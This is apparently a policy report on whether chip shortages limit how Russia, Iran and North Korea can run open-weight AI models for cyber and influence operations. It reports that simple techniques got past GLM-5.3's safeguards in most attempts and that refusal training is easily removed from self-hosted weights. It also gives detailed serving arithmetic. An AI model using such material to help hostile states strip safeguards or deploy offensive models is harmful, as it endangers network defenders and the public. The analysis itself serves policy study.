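# Inference compute as a limit on how Russia, Iran, North Korea and similar states can use AI

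## The question, the states and the arithmetic

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a computer program or a plan for breaking into a network. Inference compute is the chips, memory and running time this takes. A government that wants to use AI against its rivals needs a capable model and enough inference compute to run it as often as it needs. The model is now much easier to get than the compute, because anyone can download models that trail the best commercial ones by months. The chips are expensive, and US export controls bar the sale of advanced ones to Russia, Iran and North Korea. How far does that shortage limit what these states can do with a model they already hold? The answer probably differs between large cyber campaigns, mass influence operations and fleets of autonomous agents (models that plan, use tools and read the results in a repeating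 loop).

### What it costs to run a model

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a vast amount of text well. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's permission or knowledge.

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A study of how to protect weights from theft by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the average at four tokens for every three words. A model writes its output one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation with the weights. This work runs on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and have fast memory attached. The memory has to hold the weights, and the speed of the chip and its memory determines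 how many tokens the model writes each second.

Training and inference can use the same chips, but a developer pays to train a model once, while whoever runs it pays for every token. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. After training, anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing. RAND's figure for inference, now old, was less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the GPT-4 training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens.

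At this price, inference is cheap for someone who has stolen a model's weights. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: compute for inference and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which is harder to protect than the weights and which the thief might infer from them. RAND therefore considers misuse of stolen weights quite feasible. That seems right for a thief who wants thousands of answers, but less obviously so for one who wants billions or one who can't find anyone to sell them chips. The price per thousand tokens is not enough to settle either case.

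### Which states, and why China is not one of them

In this report, a mid-tier state is one with capable security services but no frontier AI developer and no advanced chip production. The term covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states with the same profile. It describes their position in AI, not the skill of their hackers. It is also coarse, since Russia, Iran and North Korea differ a good deal in wealth, links to foreign suppliers and what they want from AI.

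China does not belong with the mid-tier states, because its companies build the strongest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and Huawei makes accelerators. Part of this strength comes from American models. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI), six Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and used the output to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Even so, some Chinese developers' models now trail the best American ones by only months, and no mid-tier state has a developer that close. China matters to the mid-tier states as a supplier, primarily of models and potentially of chips and hosted access.

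### Open release and theft

A mid-tier state can get capable weights by downloading what a developer has published or by stealing what a developer has kept private.

Downloading an open-weight model is easy, and nobody can undo it. Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works on the published copy, but a user with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise notes in CAISI (2026) that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. A security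 service that runs such a model on its own machines therefore has no supplier who can cut it off.

The running example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The weights have been public since 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so their figures should be read with some caution, but the exact rate hardly matters for a state that holds the weights.

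Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes a 753-billion-parameter model that uses the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, with all of the improvement coming from further training. A state that had set up servers for GLM-5.2 in June should therefore have been able to run a markedly better model on them by the end of August without buying more chips.

Theft is harder, but the leading developers do not seem able to rule it out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story that places both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. The story's sources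 are two people familiar with the matter. It singles out China but does not specify which governments have hackers that skilled, so its assessment may not apply to Iran.

Stealing model weights looks like a poor way for a mid-tier state to get around a compute shortage. The state would get a better model some months early, but it would still need the compute to run it. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, reviews the possible motives. Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief could remove the safeguards or sell the weights to another government, but if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen weights are worth little extra. Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research,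 but that benefit also goes mainly to countries with enough chips to do the research.

### How far open models lag on cyber tasks

Open-weight models are free to download, so stealing a closed model gains a state roughly the number of months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI measured this lag by matching each new open-weight model to a closed model with about the same score and comparing their release dates. Recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months.

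The two ends of the newer range, 4 to 7 months, come from different tests. The shorter gap comes from 70 narrow tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, on which each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer gap comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not led the field. The range therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

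Other measurements give similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts that model's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this result does not prove that the gap has widened since the summer.

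A lag in months is also an unreliable measure when the frontier moves in jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". By July an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had also completed it, in one attempt out of ten, which suggests a lag of about three months. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. The frontier has also moved since then. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a much better defended network in every completed run. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the lag, but it could lengthen. Even if it doubled, a mid-tier state would still have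 a model about as good as the best in the world a year earlier.

### The formula

If a mid-tier state can have the model, its limit must lie elsewhere, and the usual candidate is chips. The claim that inference compute is the bottleneck can be put as a formula:

**tasks per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × share of time in use ÷ tokens per task**

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. "Tokens per second per chip" is throughput, a chip's total output across all the jobs it handles at once, and it is usually far higher than the speed any single user sees. The share of time in use allows for breakdowns, maintenance and idle hours. "Tokens per task" counts all the tokens the model processes to finish one piece of work, including reasoning that no human reads.

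In an invented example with round numbers, a state has 1,000 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, and the chips are busy half the time. They produce 1,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 × 0.5 = 43.2 billion tokens a day, enough for 4,320 tasks of 10 million tokens each. If each task is a short message of 1,000 tokens, the same chips can produce 43.2 million messages a day. Any argument about compute therefore needs to specify the task. Even within AISI's cyber tests, the token limit for a network attack was 40 times the limit for a narrow task.

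The formula simplifies in three ways that matter later. It treats its terms as independent, but throughput falls when each task involves a lot of text. It can also give a positive number for a state with too few chips to hold the model's weights in memory, when that state could complete no tasks. Finally, it counts attempts, not successes, so if a model succeeds once in ten tries, as Kimi K3 did on "The Last Ones", each success uses up ten tasks.

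Money is hardly a constraint. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised prices. A thousand such runs would cost about $46,000, a negligible sum for a security service. The bottleneck claim therefore depends on whether a state under sanctions can buy chips or rent time on someone else's. The next sections measure each term, starting with throughput and tokens per task, and then apply the results to the three uses.

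### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that Iran or North Korea "lacks the compute" for advanced AI may mean that it cannot run an advanced model at all, that it cannot run one at scale, or that it runs far less than its rivals. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

Whether a state can run the model at all depends mostly on memory. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. That is true for a hobbyist, but a government needs only one server, since a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The claim that hardware keeps a state from running the model would hold only if the state could not get even one such server, including by smuggling.

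The formula tests whether a state can run the model at scale, a claim that is meaningless unless the scale is specified. The hypothetical cluster above has more than eight times the compute a service needs to run 500 ten-million-token jobs a day, but less than a tenth of what it needs to run 50,000.

Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly run far less AI than the United States or China. This is the easiest of the three claims to document, because it takes only a comparison of chip counts. Banerjee's point about Russia and OpenAI's prices is a claim of this kind. For many purposes the gap is irrelevant. Whether a forged email deceives its reader does not depend on how many tokens American data centres produced that day. Relative compute does matter when both sides are searching for the same thing, and software flaws are the clearest case. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders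 with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker with fewer chips can no longer use it.

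## What it takes to serve one large model

Serving a model means keeping it loaded on accelerators and using it to answer requests. A security service with a single machine goes through the same stages as a commercial data centre, and a different part of the hardware limits each stage.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The server first copies the weights from disk into the fast memory attached to its chips. This takes minutes and happens only when the operator starts the model. The weights stay in memory as long as the model runs.

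When a request arrives, the model reads it, a stage that engineers call prefill. The chips process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and store intermediate results for each one in the KV cache, a region of memory that saves the model from reading the same text again. Each parameter (one of the learned numbers that make up the weights) that takes part in processing a token costs one multiplication and one addition, so:

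**operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds a second term for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. This term grows with the length of the text. Arithmetic speed limits prefill because the chips fetch each weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens.

Writing the answer, or decoding, puts the strain elsewhere. The model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch the active weights again, plus the relevant part of the KV cache. They do very little arithmetic with each number they fetch. The limit is now memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read their own memory:

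**tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

*InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, calculates how fast one server could run GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family as GLM-5.3. With one byte per parameter, each new token requires reading about 42 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, reads 38.4 terabytes per second, so one user could get about 900 tokens per second at best. Even at that speed, the server would use only about half of one per cent of its arithmetic capacity. Real speeds are lower because starting and coordinating thousands of small calculations also takes time.

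### Batching

Serving many users at once uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The chips read a weight from memory and apply it to the next token of every user's answer before reading another, so one read serves the whole batch.

Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, total output rose with each added user up to about 870 users, after which arithmetic became the limit and extra users only slowed one another down. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit came at about 130 users, because attention takes up more of the arithmetic. Epoch's calculation includes two common techniques. The first processes new prompts using arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle. The second, speculative decoding, uses a small draft model to guess several tokens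 ahead and has the large model check the guesses in one pass, which raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Larger batches slow the output each user receives. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. An operator whose jobs can run overnight can therefore get up to 30 times as much work from the same chip as one who needs the fastest replies. Much of the work an intelligence service would want from a model, such as sorting stolen documents or searching code for flaws, doesn't need fast replies.

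### Why GLM-5.3 needs much memory and little arithmetic

GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. According to SemiAnalysis, 75 of the 78 layers each have 256 experts, from which the router picks eight per token, plus one more expert that every token uses. The next token may need a different eight, so the server has to keep all the experts in memory.

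Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion parameters for the model, but some press reports give about 700 billion and others 320 billion. The smallest figure probably belongs to a different model with a similar name, which NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* describes as having 320 billion parameters. Z.ai's headline figure for the GLM-5 family is 744 billion, nine billion less than the figure on the model card. That difference is about the size of one layer, so the headline figure probably leaves out the extra layer that drafts tokens for speculative decoding.

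The number of active parameters is slightly less certain. Z.ai gives 40 billion for GLM-5, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* gives the same figure for the model on which GLM-5.3 is based. By the formula above, GLM-5.3 needs about 80 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 1.5 trillion, nearly 19 times as many.

This design helps an operator with few chips because it needs little computation per token. But the operator still has to buy enough memory to hold 753 billion parameters before the model can produce its first token.

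### Fitting GLM-5.3 on one server

The memory a server needs is:

**memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + sessions × KV cache per session**

The operator can reduce the bytes per parameter by storing each number less precisely, a technique called quantization. Developers have traditionally stored weights in 16 bits, or two bytes. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8* lists GLM-5.3 at about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits and 756 gigabytes at 8 bits, the precision of Z.ai's public release. At 4 bits the formula gives 377 gigabytes, but the real size is probably nearer 400 because compressed versions usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision.

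The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. GLM-5.3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers, or about 45 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. A session with 100,000 tokens (roughly a novel) therefore takes about 4.5 gigabytes. The table applies these figures to three kinds of eight-chip server. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules.

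| Server | Total memory | Left for KV cache at 8-bit | Left for KV cache at 4-bit | Sessions of 100,000 tokens at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Weights do not fit | About 240 GB | About 50 |
| Eight H20s | 768 GB | About 12 GB | About 370 GB | About 80 |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | About 370 GB | About 730 GB | About 160 |

The session counts are upper limits, because the serving software also needs working memory and some set-ups keep copies of the same cache on several chips. A published 4-bit version, *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8*, is roughly consistent with the H200 row. It leaves about twice as much room for the cache as the 8-bit version. Its throughput is the same because only the stored weights are smaller, and the chips still calculate in 8 bits.

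A single H100 server can therefore run GLM-5.3, but only in compressed form. The 8-bit version requires two H100 servers or one H200 server. The loss of quality at 4 bits is usually small, and Epoch AI treats 4-bit weights as the normal way to serve Kimi K2.6. KIberblick's 217-gigabyte minimum is about 2.3 bits per parameter, which is likely to reduce quality more. A government would have little reason to compress the model that far.

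The hardware also doesn't have to come from Nvidia. Z.ai lists serving software for GLM-5.2 that includes versions for Huawei's Ascend chips, and GLM-5.3 has the same architecture.

One server may not be enough for the next leading open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that it does not fit on a server with eight B200s, which are newer and larger than H200s. If the best open-weight models keep growing, the minimum purchase will too, though smaller models may catch up with Kimi K3's abilities.

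### Throughput in practice

The most useful public data from a large service come from DeepSeek's *open infra index*, which describes how the Chinese developer served its V3 and R1 models in early 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models slightly smaller than GLM-5.3, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek ran them on servers with eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Some servers only processed prompts, each handling about 73,700 tokens per second, and others only generated answers, at about 14,800 tokens per second each.

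Totals for one 24-hour period give a better estimate of an average server's output than either number, since each number applies to only part of the fleet. DeepSeek reports 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Its stated cost of $87,072, at $2 per chip per hour, implies about 227 servers. The average server therefore produced about 8,600 output tokens per second. Adding the input tokens that were not cached brings the total to about 22,000 per second.

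DeepSeek reached those numbers with a huge volume of requests. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service was writing about 90,000 answers at any moment. Outsiders have come close to its results and in one respect passed them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test by the team behind SGLang, a free program for serving models, on 12 linked servers with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token prompts, the team reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server.

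A smaller operator should expect lower throughput. SemiAnalysis' 2026 benchmark *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured 982 tokens per second per chip, or about 7,900 per server, counting input and output together. The test used 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, and each user received 50 tokens per second. With slower replies or a different mix of input and output, the best result was 2,965 per chip, or about 23,700 per server.

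A reasonable working figure for an eight-chip server of this generation is **8,000 tokens per second**, or 1,000 per chip. At this rate, a server that never stood idle would process about 690 million tokens a day. The rate is close to the H200 benchmark result at a comfortable reading speed and a little over a third of DeepSeek's fleet average. GLM-5.3 has slightly more active parameters than DeepSeek R1, so it may run somewhat slower on the same hardware. A skilled operator with plenty of work could nearly triple the rate, while a badly matched set-up could fall below a tenth of it.

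The 8,000 tokens include both input and output, because a count of output alone depends too heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of recent Nvidia chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second for 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million for 128,000-token prompts, a 40-fold drop. When input tokens are also counted, the drop is less than threefold.

Tokens that the server fetches from the cache do not count towards the 8,000, since they take very little computation. This matters a lot for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents and found that the median request to one model had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output, with more than 95% of the input available from the cache. Dividing an agent's total token count by 8,000 per second therefore overstates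 the computing time it needs, perhaps by a lot.

### Why small operators pay more per token

Epoch AI's formula for its 72-chip rack gives about 670,000 output tokens per second with 870 simultaneous users but only about 11,000 with ten, before correcting for real-world losses. The rack costs the same either way, so each token would cost about 60 times as much with ten users. The formula somewhat exaggerates this difference because it assumes the chips read every weight at each step, and ten users' requests do not use every expert in the model.

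Mixture-of-experts models make small batches less efficient, though. If the model routes each token to experts independently of the others, a hundred users of GLM-5.3 together use about 96% of the experts in each layer. The chips then process 100 times as many tokens per step as they would for one user, but read about 17 times as much data. With a thousand users they read hardly any more, so the data read per token falls by almost another factor of ten. Very large services gain most from this, and they can also spread the experts over many servers, so that each chip holds only a few experts and applies them to tokens from thousands of users.

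This penalty falls mainly on operators with few requests to process at once, so it matters less for a state than it seems. The H200 result of 7,900 tokens per second corresponds to only about 17 answers in progress at a time. Any campaign large enough to strain a server would easily generate that many.

Idle time also raises the cost of each token. An owner pays for a server whether or not it is working, so each token costs four times as much on a server used for a quarter of the day as on one in constant use. A commercial service has to keep spare chips for its busiest hours. A security service with a queue of jobs that can wait could keep its servers busy day and night, so it may have less idle time than a company.

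Older chips and slow links are harder to work around. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* found that, at 50 tokens per second for each user, the H100 produced 74 tokens per second per chip, against 982 for the H200. A million tokens cost $4.38 on the H100 and $0.34 on the H200. The gap is probably mainly because the model's 671 gigabytes of 8-bit weights do not fit in an H100 server's 640 gigabytes of memory, so the chips have to exchange data between servers, over links much slower than those inside a server. The two tests also used different serving software, which may account for part of the gap. When slower replies were acceptable, the H100's best result was 1,376 tokens per second per chip, a little under half the H200's.

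In LMSYS's 12-server test, H100s performed very well with fast links and expert tuning. An operator without these would do better to compress GLM-5.3 to 4 bits and keep each copy within one server. Newer chips would still be cheaper to run. On Qwen3.5, a smaller open-weight model, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100.

Software tuning can matter as much as the chips. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that engineers improved the serving performance of DeepSeek's V4 model a hundredfold in the 26 days after its release. An operator who runs a new model on its first day may get a tiny fraction of the performance that the same chips can deliver a month later. Much of this work goes into free programs such as SGLang, so a state under sanctions can download the improvements along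 with the model. It would still need engineers who can keep a cluster running, and it could not easily get help from the chip maker.

### Why arithmetic speed misstates a chip's value

Analysts often measure countries' chip stocks in H100-equivalents, usually by comparing each chip's arithmetic operations per second with those of an H100. The H100 and H200 are equal by that measure because they differ only in memory, but the H200 produced between 2 and 13 times as many tokens in SemiAnalysis' tests.

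The H20 shows the opposite error, because its arithmetic speed understates how well it serves a large model. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists its 8-bit arithmetic speed as 15% of the H800's, and the H800 is as fast as the H100 on this measure. A server with eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens per second and generated 5,700 output tokens per second, or 32% and 26% of what LMSYS's H100 servers achieved, even though the H20 test used prompts twice as long. Nvidia had cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet the export rules but left it with ample, fast memory, which decoding needs most.

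Epoch AI published an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, on 9 November 2026. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by memory, communication between chips and arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that improvements in inference performance can be much larger than arithmetic speed suggests. Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that computing capacity by the older measure grew only 2.6-fold over the same period.

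Memory explains part of the difference. The weights take up a fixed amount of space, so any added memory goes entirely to the KV cache. In tests with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and a B200 server for 22 million, although the B300 has only 50% more memory.

Comparing computing capacity in H100-equivalents therefore probably understates how far states that depend on older chips trail the United States in inference, and the gap widens as American companies install newer hardware. It would also undervalue a shipment of H20s, which would add little arithmetic speed but could serve a model like GLM-5.3 at a useful rate.

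## Why reasoning models and agents use more compute per task

An operator's server setup can change throughput by a factor of about 30, but the number of tokens used per task can vary by a factor of thousands. Much of that variation is deliberate, because a model usually does better when it uses more compute on a task. Developers have relied heavily on this effect, known as inference-time scaling, since 2024.

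### Four ways to use more compute

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This multiplies the number of output tokens, each of which takes more server time than an input token. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, reports that one Anthropic model from early 2025 could make good use of chains up to 30 times as long as its predecessor's. A single chain cannot run in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens per second, 30,000 tokens of reasoning take ten minutes, however many chips the operator owns.

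An operator can also run the model many times on the same task and keep the best result. This multiplies both input and output by the number of attempts, but all the attempts can run at once. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. The true odds are usually worse because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts also require an easy way to recognise success. Running a test can show whether a program works, but there is no easy way to judge a propaganda post, at least until people have read it.

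Agents add a cost of their own, because the history they send back at every step keeps growing. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists what it includes: the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the files the agent has read and the record of every tool call so far. The total that the model reads is therefore:

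**total input ≈ steps × starting prompt + tokens added per step × steps² ÷ 2**

In a long session the second term dominates, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the amount of reading. The steps have to run in order because the agent needs the result of each one to choose the next.

Several agents can share a task, which saves time but usually uses more tokens. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by Ord in which a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each agent on the team used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Larger teams bring diminishing returns because agents duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Ten times as many agents achieved only as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. If that pattern holds, a hundred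 times as many agents would achieve only as much as one agent with 9 to 25 times as many tokens.

The extra compute depends on how easily the task can be divided. Doubleword, a company that sells inference, compared one agent with a team on a job that was mostly reading a large collection of files. The single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover 7% of the collection, 95% of them from rereading its own history. The team finished the whole job with 5.6 million. Most of this difference follows from the formula above, since ten sessions of ten steps involve about a tenth as much rereading as one session of a hundred steps. Doubleword has a commercial interest in the result and chose a job that splits easily, so the saving is probably close to the best case.

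Not every agent needs the best model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite. Quality was similar whether a leading model did all the work or only planned it and left the rest to a cheaper model, but the costs differed greatly. A state with one large server and a stock of older chips could run the planning model on the server and smaller models, which need much less memory, on the older chips.

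### Why rereading costs less than reading

The KV cache lets the server skip nearly all the computation needed to reprocess an agent's history, but only up to the first change in the text, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If an agent changes a word near the start of its history, the server has to process everything after that word again.

The cache saves computation but takes up memory. When it is full, the server has to drop some sessions or move them to slower storage, and the model has to process a dropped session again from the start. An operator who is short of memory can therefore run short of compute as well.

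Commercial prices reflect the difference. OpenRouter reports that on current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new input token and a fiftieth as much as an output token. A million typical agent tokens cost about $0.51 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with caching, compared with $2.08 without it. On some of the newest models, cached tokens cost a twentieth as much as new input tokens.

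The share of an agent's input that comes from the cache depends on software and on how the operator routes requests. In January 2026, the median provider on OpenRouter served 44% of agents' input from the cache. By September, the median was 85%, and DeepSeek had the highest share at about 96%. A state's engineers might start closer to 44% than to 85%, though they could copy many of the methods behind the increase.

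### How much of today's token use comes from agents

OpenRouter sorts its customers' accounts into agentic, human and mixed, using signals such as how often they call tools. Agents first used more tokens than humans on 6 February 2026, and in the last week of September they used about seven times as many. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) gives 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. This fivefold ratio matches figures from 21 August that PPC Land traces to a newsletter by the investment firm a16z, so the totals probably date from August too.

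These figures are most likely daily totals. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the platform's total for October at 790 trillion tokens, 37% more than in September. If 7.3 trillion were a weekly figure, traffic would have had to grow more than tenfold between August and September. Agents accounted for 76% of the October total, up from 8% a year earlier. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's inference, according to SaaStr, and its customers are largely developers, so agents' share may well be lower elsewhere.

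Token counts also exaggerate how much compute agents use. In September, just under 90% of agents' tokens came from the cache and about 1% were output. Most tokens in human use were new input, and about 12% were output. Agents used seven times as many tokens as humans overall, but about the same number when cached tokens are excluded. Humans received more output than agents did.

### One task in four modes

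Suppose an analyst wants to check an 8,000-token code file for a security flaw. The analyst has one eight-chip server that runs continuously at the working rate of 8,000 tokens per second, or about 690 million tokens a day. The token counts below are invented but consistent with the measurements above.

In the simplest mode, the model reads the file and writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, which makes 9,000 in all.

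A reasoning model reads the same file but writes 30,000 tokens, including its working, for a total of 38,000. That is about four times as many tokens, but the answer would take between seven and eight times as much server time at the speeds LMSYS measured on its H100 servers.

An agent can open other files, run the program and test its guesses. Suppose it takes 100 steps, and at each one the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,000. By the last step the model is reading a history of 156,500 tokens, and over the session it reads and writes a total of 8.3 million. Only about 157,000 of these are new: the original file, the tool results and the model's own writing. If the cache works perfectly, the chips process only these new tokens. If 13% of tokens miss the cache or are output, a mix OpenRouter describes as typical, the chips process about 1.1 million.

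The most compute-intensive mode multiplies every figure by 100, because the analyst starts 100 such sessions with slightly different instructions and keeps the best finding.

| Mode | Tokens read and written | Tokens processed afresh | Tasks per day on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 9,000 | 9,000 | About 77,000 |
| Reasoning answer | 38,000 | 38,000 | About 18,000 |
| Agent session | 8.3 million | 157,000 to 1.1 million | 640 to 4,400 |
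| 100 agent sessions | 830 million | 16 million to 110 million | 6 to 44 |

The same server can therefore answer the question tens of thousands of times a day or a few dozen times at most, depending on the mode. Without caching, a single task in the last mode would take more than a day. At the 44% cache rate typical in January, the server would complete about 150 single sessions a day. The table somewhat overstates the server's capacity in the last three modes because it holds throughput constant. In practice, long histories and a larger share of output would both reduce throughput.

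Running all 100 sessions at once would take about 700 gigabytes of cache at their full length, which only just fits alongside the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 on a server with eight H200s. On a smaller server, the analyst could run them in batches and get the same result later. An operator with few chips can therefore still do parallel work of this kind by taking more time, provided the answer is still useful when it arrives.

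### Equal gains at a rising price

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made reasoning models famous. OpenAI published a chart in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose in a nearly straight line as it used more compute per question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, points out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal distance along it multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means:

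**score ≈ a + b × log(compute per task)**

If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the next 10 points need a hundred times the original compute, and the 10 after that a thousand times. On a linear axis, the line would flatten. Ord complains that the chart makes poor returns look like steady progress.

Running a model repeatedly on the same problem produces much the same shape. Ord cites a 2024 study, *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Its results also rose in roughly straight lines on a logarithmic axis. A mix of easy and hard problems can alone produce this pattern. Suppose a model solves a third of the problems once in ten tries, a third once in a hundred and a third once in a thousand. Ten attempts per problem will solve most of the first group, but each further group takes ten times as many attempts as the one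 before. OpenAI's chart therefore could not show whether o1 did better than repeated guessing, although Ord thought o1 probably did.

The results for o3, in December 2024, were more dramatic but harder to interpret. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, rose from 32% to 88% in a few months. But the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, a thousand times as much as an untrained person. The $3,000 estimate was probably too low. By April 2025 the estimate for the cheaper version of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and Ord (2025) presumed that the cost of the expensive version had risen in proportion, to $30,000. Ord later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the model wrote as much text for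 each puzzle as there is in the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

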